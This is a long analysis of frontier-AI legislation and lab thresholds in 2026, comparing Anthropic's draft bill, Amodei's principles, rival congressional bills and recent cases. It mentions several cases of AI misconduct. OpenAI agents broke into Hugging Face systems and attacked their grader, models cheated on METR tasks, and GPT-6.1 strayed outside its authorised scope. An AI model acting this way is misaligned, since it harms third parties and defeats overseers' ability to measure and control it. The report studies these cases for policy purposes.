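| Process | Convener | Who holds the pen | What companies may do | Resulting line | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The Commission's AI Office | Independent chairs | Comment on drafts and attend separate workshops; define their own risk tiers | Four required areas of danger, with levels set by each signatory | Voluntary code under a binding law; the Commission can order changes, restrict models and impose fines |
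| *Guardrails for growth* | A House of Commons committee | MPs | Give evidence in public | Acceptable risk for ministers to define; a regulator with power to stop models | None without a new law |
| Manchester Compact | The UK government, through the G20 | The prime minister's office for the guardrails; AISI for the standards | Advise the prime minister and work with AISI | Four broad guardrails; standards promised | None yet; a G20 agreement would be political |
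| Beijing statement | IDAIS | Scientists | Prove that their systems stay behind the lines | Five red lines without numbers | None |
| Global Call | Three research and policy organisations | The organisers; scientists and diplomats for the lines themselves | Sign, as individuals or organisations | A request for red lines by the end of 2026 | None |
| Athens Roundtable | The Future Society | The Future Society | Join the closed discussion | Suggested lines in seven areas, without full consensus | None |

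## What would Anthropic's draft federal bill let the government stop, and how do rival proposals differ?

Anthropic's draft bill would let the US government stop the release or use of a frontier model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. A federal judge would also have to give the order. The main rival bills would give officials more power to act, and Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for a broader power than the draft contains.

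### The framework behind the bill

Anthropic (2026) set out the bill's main ideas in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published on 10 June according to Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026). The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The EU uses the same compute threshold, while California's is ten times higher. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and suggests a capability threshold might then make more sense.

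A covered developer would have to test its models for four "enumerated risks": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or amplify the other three. It would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, report on its risks at least every six months, and tell a government agency about critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include the theft of a model's weights and, under certain conditions, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment, who would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and a company's worldwide revenue.

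Anthropic was less definite about stopping a model. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, and it offered legislators a set of options to combine. Under the main option, an agency could act on four kinds of violation: skipping a required report or evaluation, choosing an evaluator who was unqualified or had an interest in the result, giving the evaluator too little time or access, and deploying models found to pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

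Most of these violations are procedural, so they are fairly easy to prove. An agency could delay a developer's next model because the company gave its evaluator only a weekend to examine the last one, and the agency would not have to show that anyone was in danger.

Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. Congress could require the agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one, and could let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. For "imminent catastrophic risks", Anthropic suggested faster lawsuits, or provisional orders that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

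### What the draft would allow

Anthropic turned these options into a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, dated 29 September. Politico obtained the draft and reported on 16 October that the company had been pitching it to lawmakers. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, calls it an early, private draft.

Like the framework, the draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Under the draft, the incident reports would go to the Commerce Department. The government's power to stop a model would be narrower than these duties and would depend on a distinction that press accounts tend to blur.

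The draft defines an "enumerated risk" as a danger from the creation or release of a biological weapon, from a cyberattack, or from a model evading its developer's controls. The danger must also threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The government could suspend a model only for an "imminent enumerated risk", which must also be close in time.

The bill's duties to test and disclose would apply from the start, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* suggests that none of the bill would apply until disaster was close. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not meet the threshold for government intervention. Neither would a foreseeable risk of $20 billion in damage that was not imminent,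 which seems the more serious gap.

A suspension would begin with an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would examine each developer and its models periodically. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an evaluator who finds that one of the bill's listed risks is imminent would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Commerce would then decide whether it agrees. With the Commerce Secretary's approval, the department could ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC, to suspend the model.

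The 72-hour reporting period starts when the assessment ends. An evaluator who saw something alarming in the first week of a two-month review could therefore finish the review before telling the government, although a conscientious one presumably would not wait.

Much would depend on how a judge interpreted "imminent". Suppose tests show a model could guide a beginner through making a deadly virus, the developer plans to release it next week, and nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. The government has a case if "imminent" describes the risk, because the danger begins on the day of release. If the word describes the attack, the government has no case until a plot emerges, and by then the model may have been in public use for months. Press accounts attach the word to the "risk" or "danger", which slightly favours the first reading, but a developer's lawyers would argue for the second.

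An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the framework. That fairly describes the duties to test and disclose, but the power to stop a model has changed more. Under the framework's main option, a developer that obstructed an evaluator could lose the right to release its next model. The draft, as reported, would allow officials to block a model only over an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. A developer that refused to cooperate might still face penalties, but it could keep its model on the market while paying them. The draft also drops automated research, one of the framework's four risks, from the dangers that can lead to a suspension. In one respect it seems to give officials slightly more freedom, because Commerce could determine for itself that a risk was imminent.

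Anthropic has not set itself a red line for cyberattacks. The draft would give the government one, though at a level of harm that few single attacks would reach.

### A figure from California

Anthropic defends the harm threshold by pointing out that it comes from California law. Business Today also reports that the draft mirrors language in SB 53, and the framework had already recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with that law. The figures are California's, but the state uses them for a different purpose.

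SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a developer has to write about. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explains that the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that misjudges such a risk may damage its reputation, and it may be fined if it breaks its published commitments. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. California's legislators did not have to decide how dangerous a model must be before the state should stop it, because the bill gave the state no power to stop models.

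If the figure is set too high, the public therefore learns less under a disclosure law about the dangers that fall below it, while the draft bill would give the government no power to suspend a model that posed those dangers, even if they were certain.

California's SB 53 also treats imminence differently from the draft. Under SB 53, an imminent threat only shortens the deadline for reporting an incident. Anthropic's framework similarly treats imminence as a reason for a faster remedy. Under the draft, officials must prove imminence before they can get any suspension. Defenders of the draft therefore cannot cite SB 53 to justify this requirement, which probably restricts the government more than the dollar figure does.

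The defence is still partly right. If Anthropic had chosen its own number, people would reasonably have suspected it of picking one that its models were unlikely to reach. A shared definition would also let a developer assess a model once for both laws. And there is a good case for setting a higher threshold for a power to take a product off the market than for a duty to describe its risks. But someone would still have to justify the specific threshold, and citing a disclosure law is not enough to justify it.

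The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and critical incident reporting. These include the disclosure and incident reporting rules at the core of SB 53, the law the draft borrows from. According to Business Today, technology companies complain about the cost of complying with different state regulations, while most Democrats resist weakening the safeguards in states such as California, Illinois and New York.

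Under the framework, Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only on the specific matters that regime regulated. The draft appears to meet the second condition, since it lists particular subjects. It is doubtful that it meets the first, because its power to stop a model is weaker than the framework's main option. Anthropic could answer that California would lose no power to stop a model, since SB 53 relies on disclosure and fines.

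### The bar on other agencies

Only Commerce could take a developer to court under this procedure. The draft would forbid any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The framework contains no such rule. On 12 June, two days after publishing the framework, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of US export restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Anthropic probably added the rule because of that experience.

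If every suspension had to go through the Commerce Department, a developer would know which officials it had to satisfy, and an administration with a grudge could not search for whichever agency had the most convenient power. That is a real concern after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The drawback is that an intelligence agency with secret evidence that a model was about to help an attacker would have to persuade the Commerce Secretary, whose department also promotes American exports.

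Nathan Calvin has objected to the draft's limits, and Anthony Cimino has replied in its defence that liability and other government powers would remain. People harmed by a model could therefore still sue its developer. The framework supports Cimino on this point, recommending that compliance with a federal law give a developer no immunity and no presumption against liability. The threat of a lawsuit may well make a company more careful, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release. Courts award damages after the harm, and no developer could fully pay for a pandemic.

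How courts read the bar would determine which other powers the government keeps. The government could presumably still refuse to buy a model, or prosecute someone who committed a crime with it. It is less clear whether the bar would cover export controls. Anthropic disabled its own models after the June order, so the government could argue that it had suspended nothing. If a court accepted that argument, the bar would not prevent a repeat of the June episode, which seems to have prompted it. If the court rejected the argument, the draft would remove a power that the government had recently used, and Cimino's reply would be weaker.

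CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

### Amodei's five rules

On 30 November Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay in which he proposed five principles for a law on frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set them out in detail:

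1. Developers assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
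4. When a model is much more capable than its predecessors, the developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth rule's trigger clearly differs from the draft's. The draft requires the government to show that a disaster of a given size is near, while the fifth rule would require it to show that a model's abilities had outgrown its protections, which tests can reveal before anyone is in danger. The essay also extends the government's power to training, whereas the draft, as reported, would let it block only release or use.

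The fifth rule resembles the thresholds in company policies, except that Amodei would have a qualified agency, such as the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, set the level instead of the company. Diario TI notes that he proposed no values himself. He prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power. The thresholds would probably be harder to write into law than the draft's $1 billion figure, because the agency would first have to decide what counts as a matching improvement in safety.

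Amodei also shifted his position on state law, though less clearly. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Suppose a state required developers to report a serious incident within five days, while federal law allowed fifteen. The state rule would survive if federal law were a floor, but the draft's override of state incident reporting would displace it. Because he wrote "primarily" and "most", Amodei could reconcile the two by saying that incident reporting is an exception. On liability, he kept to the framework's position that obeying the new rules should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care.

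Amodei said he supported a floor because the situation was urgent. A bill that overrode state laws had also become harder to pass since Anthropic wrote its draft, because Democrats had won both houses of Congress four weeks before the essay.

#### The waiting period

The fourth rule addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks today's AI cannot yet do this without people but may be able to soon, and he called attempting it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". He compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and give people time to study a new model before it is used in that cycle. The draft bill's reported grounds for a suspension include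 nothing comparable.

Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait, less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. A 90-day wait would force a company to plan its research differently. It would last about two-thirds of the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, while 14 days is about a tenth of the time between those releases.

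A reasonable explanation for the difference is that a company that waits three months on its own falls behind its rivals, whereas a law would hold back all American developers equally. Amodei also describes the trial as an experiment, so its length may change. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the exemption depends on a line between capability research and safety research that Anthropic draws for itself. A law would have the same difficulty, because some research, such as work on getting a model to follow instructions, can make it both safer and more useful.

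Other critics distrusted the regulator rather than the company. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Anthropic's draft bill addresses this objection better than the essay does, because a judge and a narrow trigger would both restrain the officials. In the essay, Amodei asked for clear procedures but a much broader trigger. Zvi had nearly the opposite worry, that mandatory tests and audits might not constrain companies. He could not see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not easily game.

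### The rival bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, they took it from a much longer discussion draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act. Overriding state AI laws was part of the deal from the beginning. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would sign on to such a bill. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support one.

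The rival bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The News International compares it with Anthropic's draft and mentions no requirement that the danger be imminent. If the bill has no such requirement, officials could act on test results that might come too early to justify action under Anthropic's procedure, which would help explain Bullock's ranking of the two proposals.

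Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. On state law, her new version is closer to Amodei's essay than to Anthropic's draft.

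In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on its terms in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The senators were still discussing how much power to give the government and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

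Under the Senate bill, the government blocks the model and the company has to sue in federal court to release it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to sue in federal court, and the model stays available until the judge rules. If a case takes two months and the judge grants no interim order, the Senate bill would keep a harmless model off the market for that time, while Anthropic's draft would leave a dangerous one in use. Leaving a dangerous model in use is far worse if it can help someone make a biological weapon, but blocking a harmless one is the greater concern if the government might use the power to punish a company it dislikes.

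In late October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a report by Punchbowl, a news outlet covering Congress, that the three senators had nearly agreed on a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Anthropic wanted to go further than the senators on disclosure by requiring public disclosures about the risks of AI systems. It wanted weaker enforcement than they did, and objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power", which seems to mean a standing authority to seek court orders against developers. The report rests on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, one developer's objections were enough to delay a bill that would regulate it.

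About five weeks later, Amodei called for regulators who could block training. Either Anthropic had changed its position, or it objects only to some ways of giving the government that power. The essay alone does not show which.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a bipartisan group of other members of Congress introduced a bill that would bypass Commerce and let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm", as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported. The phrase "capable of" sets a very broad capability threshold that, read literally, could cover even a model whose safeguards worked perfectly. The power would also conflict directly with the bar on other agencies in Anthropic's draft.

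### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has published principles and a June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework. The blueprint proposes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would make government purchases depend on meeting the requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements rely on methods and documents that do not yet exist, including ways of carrying out the evaluations. It says the blueprint lists as obligations what are actually sequential steps with unstated prerequisites. A legislature could therefore enact requirements that nobody can yet carry out.

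The criticism also applies to Anthropic's proposals, but Anthropic admits the problem more openly. The framework acknowledges that no mature system of independent evaluation exists yet and suggests public or pooled funding to build one.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a red line. They wrote that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). They also called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".

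OpenAI's sentence on thresholds would require a developer to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's version is stricter in principle, but it doesn't specify where the thresholds lie, who judges the safeguards, or what happens to a developer that goes further without showing they are good enough. Anthropic's draft covers the corresponding points in ways that favour the developer.

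The table sets out the main proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | What would justify stopping a model | Who could stop it | Companies' part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft (AEGIS Act) | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a listed danger | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Anthropic wrote it; developers may pay the evaluators | Private draft circulating in Congress |
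| Amodei's essay | An unacceptable risk, or capabilities beyond an agency's thresholds without matching safeguards | Regulators, under clear procedures | Companies admit outside evaluators; an agency sets the thresholds | Principles without bill text |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous deployment | The federal government | Stakeholders could comment on the earlier discussion draft | Introduced in the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
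| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | A model that the government judges unsafe | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Anthropic negotiated over disclosure and enforcement | Reportedly on hold in late October |
| OpenAI's proposals | Passing a capability threshold without showing that safeguards are sufficient | Left open | OpenAI wrote them; developers supply the evidence | Blueprint and principles without bill text |

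Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and a majority of more than 80 in the House, by Lau and colleagues' count. Thune and Cruz will lose the positions they have used to lead the Senate talks. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, will probably gain influence over what replaces their draft. She raised concerns about the talks in September, Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, and that on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

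## Who decides that a line has been crossed, and on what evidence?

In most of the 2026 cases, the developer decided whether a model had crossed a line, using its own tests. In June, the US government restricted two Anthropic models by formal order, without having published a threshold for doing so. Outside evaluators saw more than before but had no power to stop a model, and twice their measurements left it unclear whether the model had crossed a line.

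| Case in 2026 | Who measured | Who decided | Published line | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Amazon researchers, then Anthropic and the government | The Commerce Department | None | Both models went offline worldwide |
| Anthropic's July models | Anthropic, later METR | Anthropic | A doubling in the pace of AI progress | Anthropic reported in August that it had not reached a factor of two |
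| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | OpenAI | Critical level for cybersecurity | Release with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic | Anthropic | CB-1 and CB-2, its lower and upper thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | OpenAI | No capability level cited | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic | Anthropic | No threshold cited | Training put off by at least six weeks |

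### The June order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign staff. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

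The legal basis was export control law, under which Commerce can tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries, including Russia and China. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

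The first provision fits badly, because the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. More basically, it is unclear whether letting someone use a model exports anything. The user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never the weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of the model's answers, so access gradually gives the technology away. The Harvard essay questions this argument, because the same rules exempt compiled software from the controls on sharing technology with foreigners inside the US, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

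Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more sympathetic to the government's case. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, because an answer that helps someone build tools for a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. But he also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, while Anthropic negotiated instead.

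The letter gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it believed the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had found the bypass. David Sacks, giving the government's side, said the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that Fable 5 had found only minor, already known software flaws. It later gave the same problems to other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could match the one demonstration of an attack.

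Sacks and Anthropic were partly arguing about different things. Sacks was concerned that a safeguard had failed, while Anthropic argued that the failure gave an attacker nothing new. A published threshold would have determined which point mattered. Anthropic would probably have had the better case under a threshold that counted only the extra help a model gives, as OpenAI's biological threshold does, and the government under one that required the safeguards to hold.

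No such threshold was public. An executive order of 2 June had called for criteria to identify the models that the government should review, but HSF Kramer reported that officials had published no procedures, standards or definitions by late June. Rozenshtein called the export directive a "standardless export letter". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found the directive's breadth unprecedented and noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models.

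It is also unclear who in the government evaluated the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported testimony to a House committee in July by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that handles export controls. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision, saying that none needed to. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had apparently prompted the order. Officials may have had other evidence that they did not disclose.

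Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June in much the same way. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referring to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The "now" implies that the risk had fallen, but a developer could not tell from it what level of risk would lead to another order.

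Rasser (2026) concludes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks remedies proportionate to the problem. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model because of a flaw in one filter. The episode also changed the voluntary review that Trump had set up ten days before the letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not go through the voluntary review.

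In response, Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that rates how serious a bypass is by four criteria: how much more it lets a user do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could find it. These criteria are sensible. Anthropic also used the first one to defend itself in June, so if officials adopt the standard, they will be adopting the company's side of that argument.

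### OpenAI's findings on Astra

OpenAI had already published a line for hacking ability, the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, Reuters reported, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached it. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations.

"Cannot rule out" and "has reached" put the burden of proof in different places. Suppose evaluators expect a Critical model to complete five of ten difficult attacks, and the model they test completes three. They have not shown that it is Critical or that it is safe, since better tools might have got it to five. This result is a reason for precautions under "cannot rule out" but not under "has reached". OpenAI took precautions in August while still unsure, which is more cautious than its written thresholds strictly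 require.

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level, but most of the known delay came before the company formally found that a model had reached that level. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. By the time OpenAI declared the line crossed, it was nearly ready to release the model.

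OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the line and that the safeguards were good enough to release it anyway. Customers can't easily check the first judgment, because the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. That restriction is sensible, but it leaves most people relying on OpenAI's account of what it restricted. The second judgment matters more commercially because it allows OpenAI to sell the model.

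By contrast, the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. Because the tests measured behaviour, a more capable model could pass where GPT-6.1 failed. The decision is some evidence that a company will act against its commercial interest without an outside order. But nobody else can apply OpenAI's test standard until "reliably" is defined with a number. A model that strays once in a thousand tasks might be acceptable for drafting emails but dangerous for running a company's servers.

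### Anthropic's findings on Opus 5.5 and its next model

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Reaching CB-1 changed little, because Anthropic only has to keep up protections it already had. The CB-2 finding mattered more, because reaching CB-2 would have called for protections across more kinds of use.

CB-2 is also much harder to test. It depends on whether a model could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists on a team making a new weapon. The direct experiment would give some teams a specialist and others the model and compare what they built, but nobody should run it. Evaluators have to rely on safer laboratory tasks and expert opinion instead. Two careful groups could disagree about the same results, which leaves the decision to Anthropic's own executives.

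The delay announced on 30 November is a stranger case, since the company could not have tested a model that did not yet exist. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". So the company assessed itself and found that it fell short. WPXI adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The announcement does not tie "satisfied" to a published threshold, so an outsider cannot predict when training will start. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's leaders wrote about a similar step with their own next flagship model.

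Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. But the same post also provides the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights against theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this hostile critic believes the schedule changed. Securities law gave the public more assurance about the delay than the safety policy did, but no assurance that six weeks is long enough.

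### Three measurements of one model

Even an outside evaluator's measurements can leave a model's capabilities very uncertain, as METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR uses a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June it published three estimates for Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored the cases where the model cheated, getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Counting those cases as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest.

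The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Suppose a law required a safety review for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, one working week. Sol would be far below the line on one scoring and well above it on the other two. Unless the law specified how to score cheating, the result would also depend on the scoring for any other line between about a day and a half and nearly two months of full-time work.

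Each method can be defended. If the line is about replacing a skilled worker, scoring a faked result as a failure seems right, because the model has not done the work. The case for scoring it as a success is that finding the loophole may take considerable skill, and a criminal won't care whether the model used the approved route. Leaving out the affected attempts distorts the result if the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks, even though it sounds neutral.

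Counting cheating as failure also makes a model look weaker the more it cheats, so a model that cheats often could stay under a line that an equally capable model would cross without cheating. A regulator could deal with this by fixing the scoring rule in advance and making frequent cheating a separate reason for review. Those steps would not make a 40-hour line usable, because METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. That limit rules out two of its three figures for Sol, however it scores them.

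### Whether Anthropic's progress had doubled

METR had to judge a closer case at Anthropic. One part of the company's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of progress. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

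In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so a low risk is weak evidence that the models had not reached the warning level. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

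The evidence was too rough to support fine distinctions about how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR's best estimate for October was that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could be far from a doubling or could have passed one long ago. With a range that wide, it makes little sense to argue over 1.97 versus 2. METR also measured against a fixed stretch of recent history, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace the company has seen without much help from AI. Anterola and colleagues, using only public scores and a different period, got 2.7.

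Someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, because Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply only to models that have. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the investigation, wrote that on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed it, but her view is not binding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted many of METR's conclusions and promised a further report on where the company stands against its own policy.

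### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The thresholds discussed so far are based on what a model can do or how fast models are improving. A harm threshold is based on how much damage follows, and the July attack on Hugging Face is the most serious public case against which to test one. During an evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets, and Ball (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that they also tried to hack the program grading them.

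The harm the breach caused would almost certainly not have met a threshold of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The breach apparently hurt nobody, and no estimate of losses near $1 billion has emerged. Anthropic's draft bill covers this kind of danger, so the breach falls short only in the amount of harm it caused.

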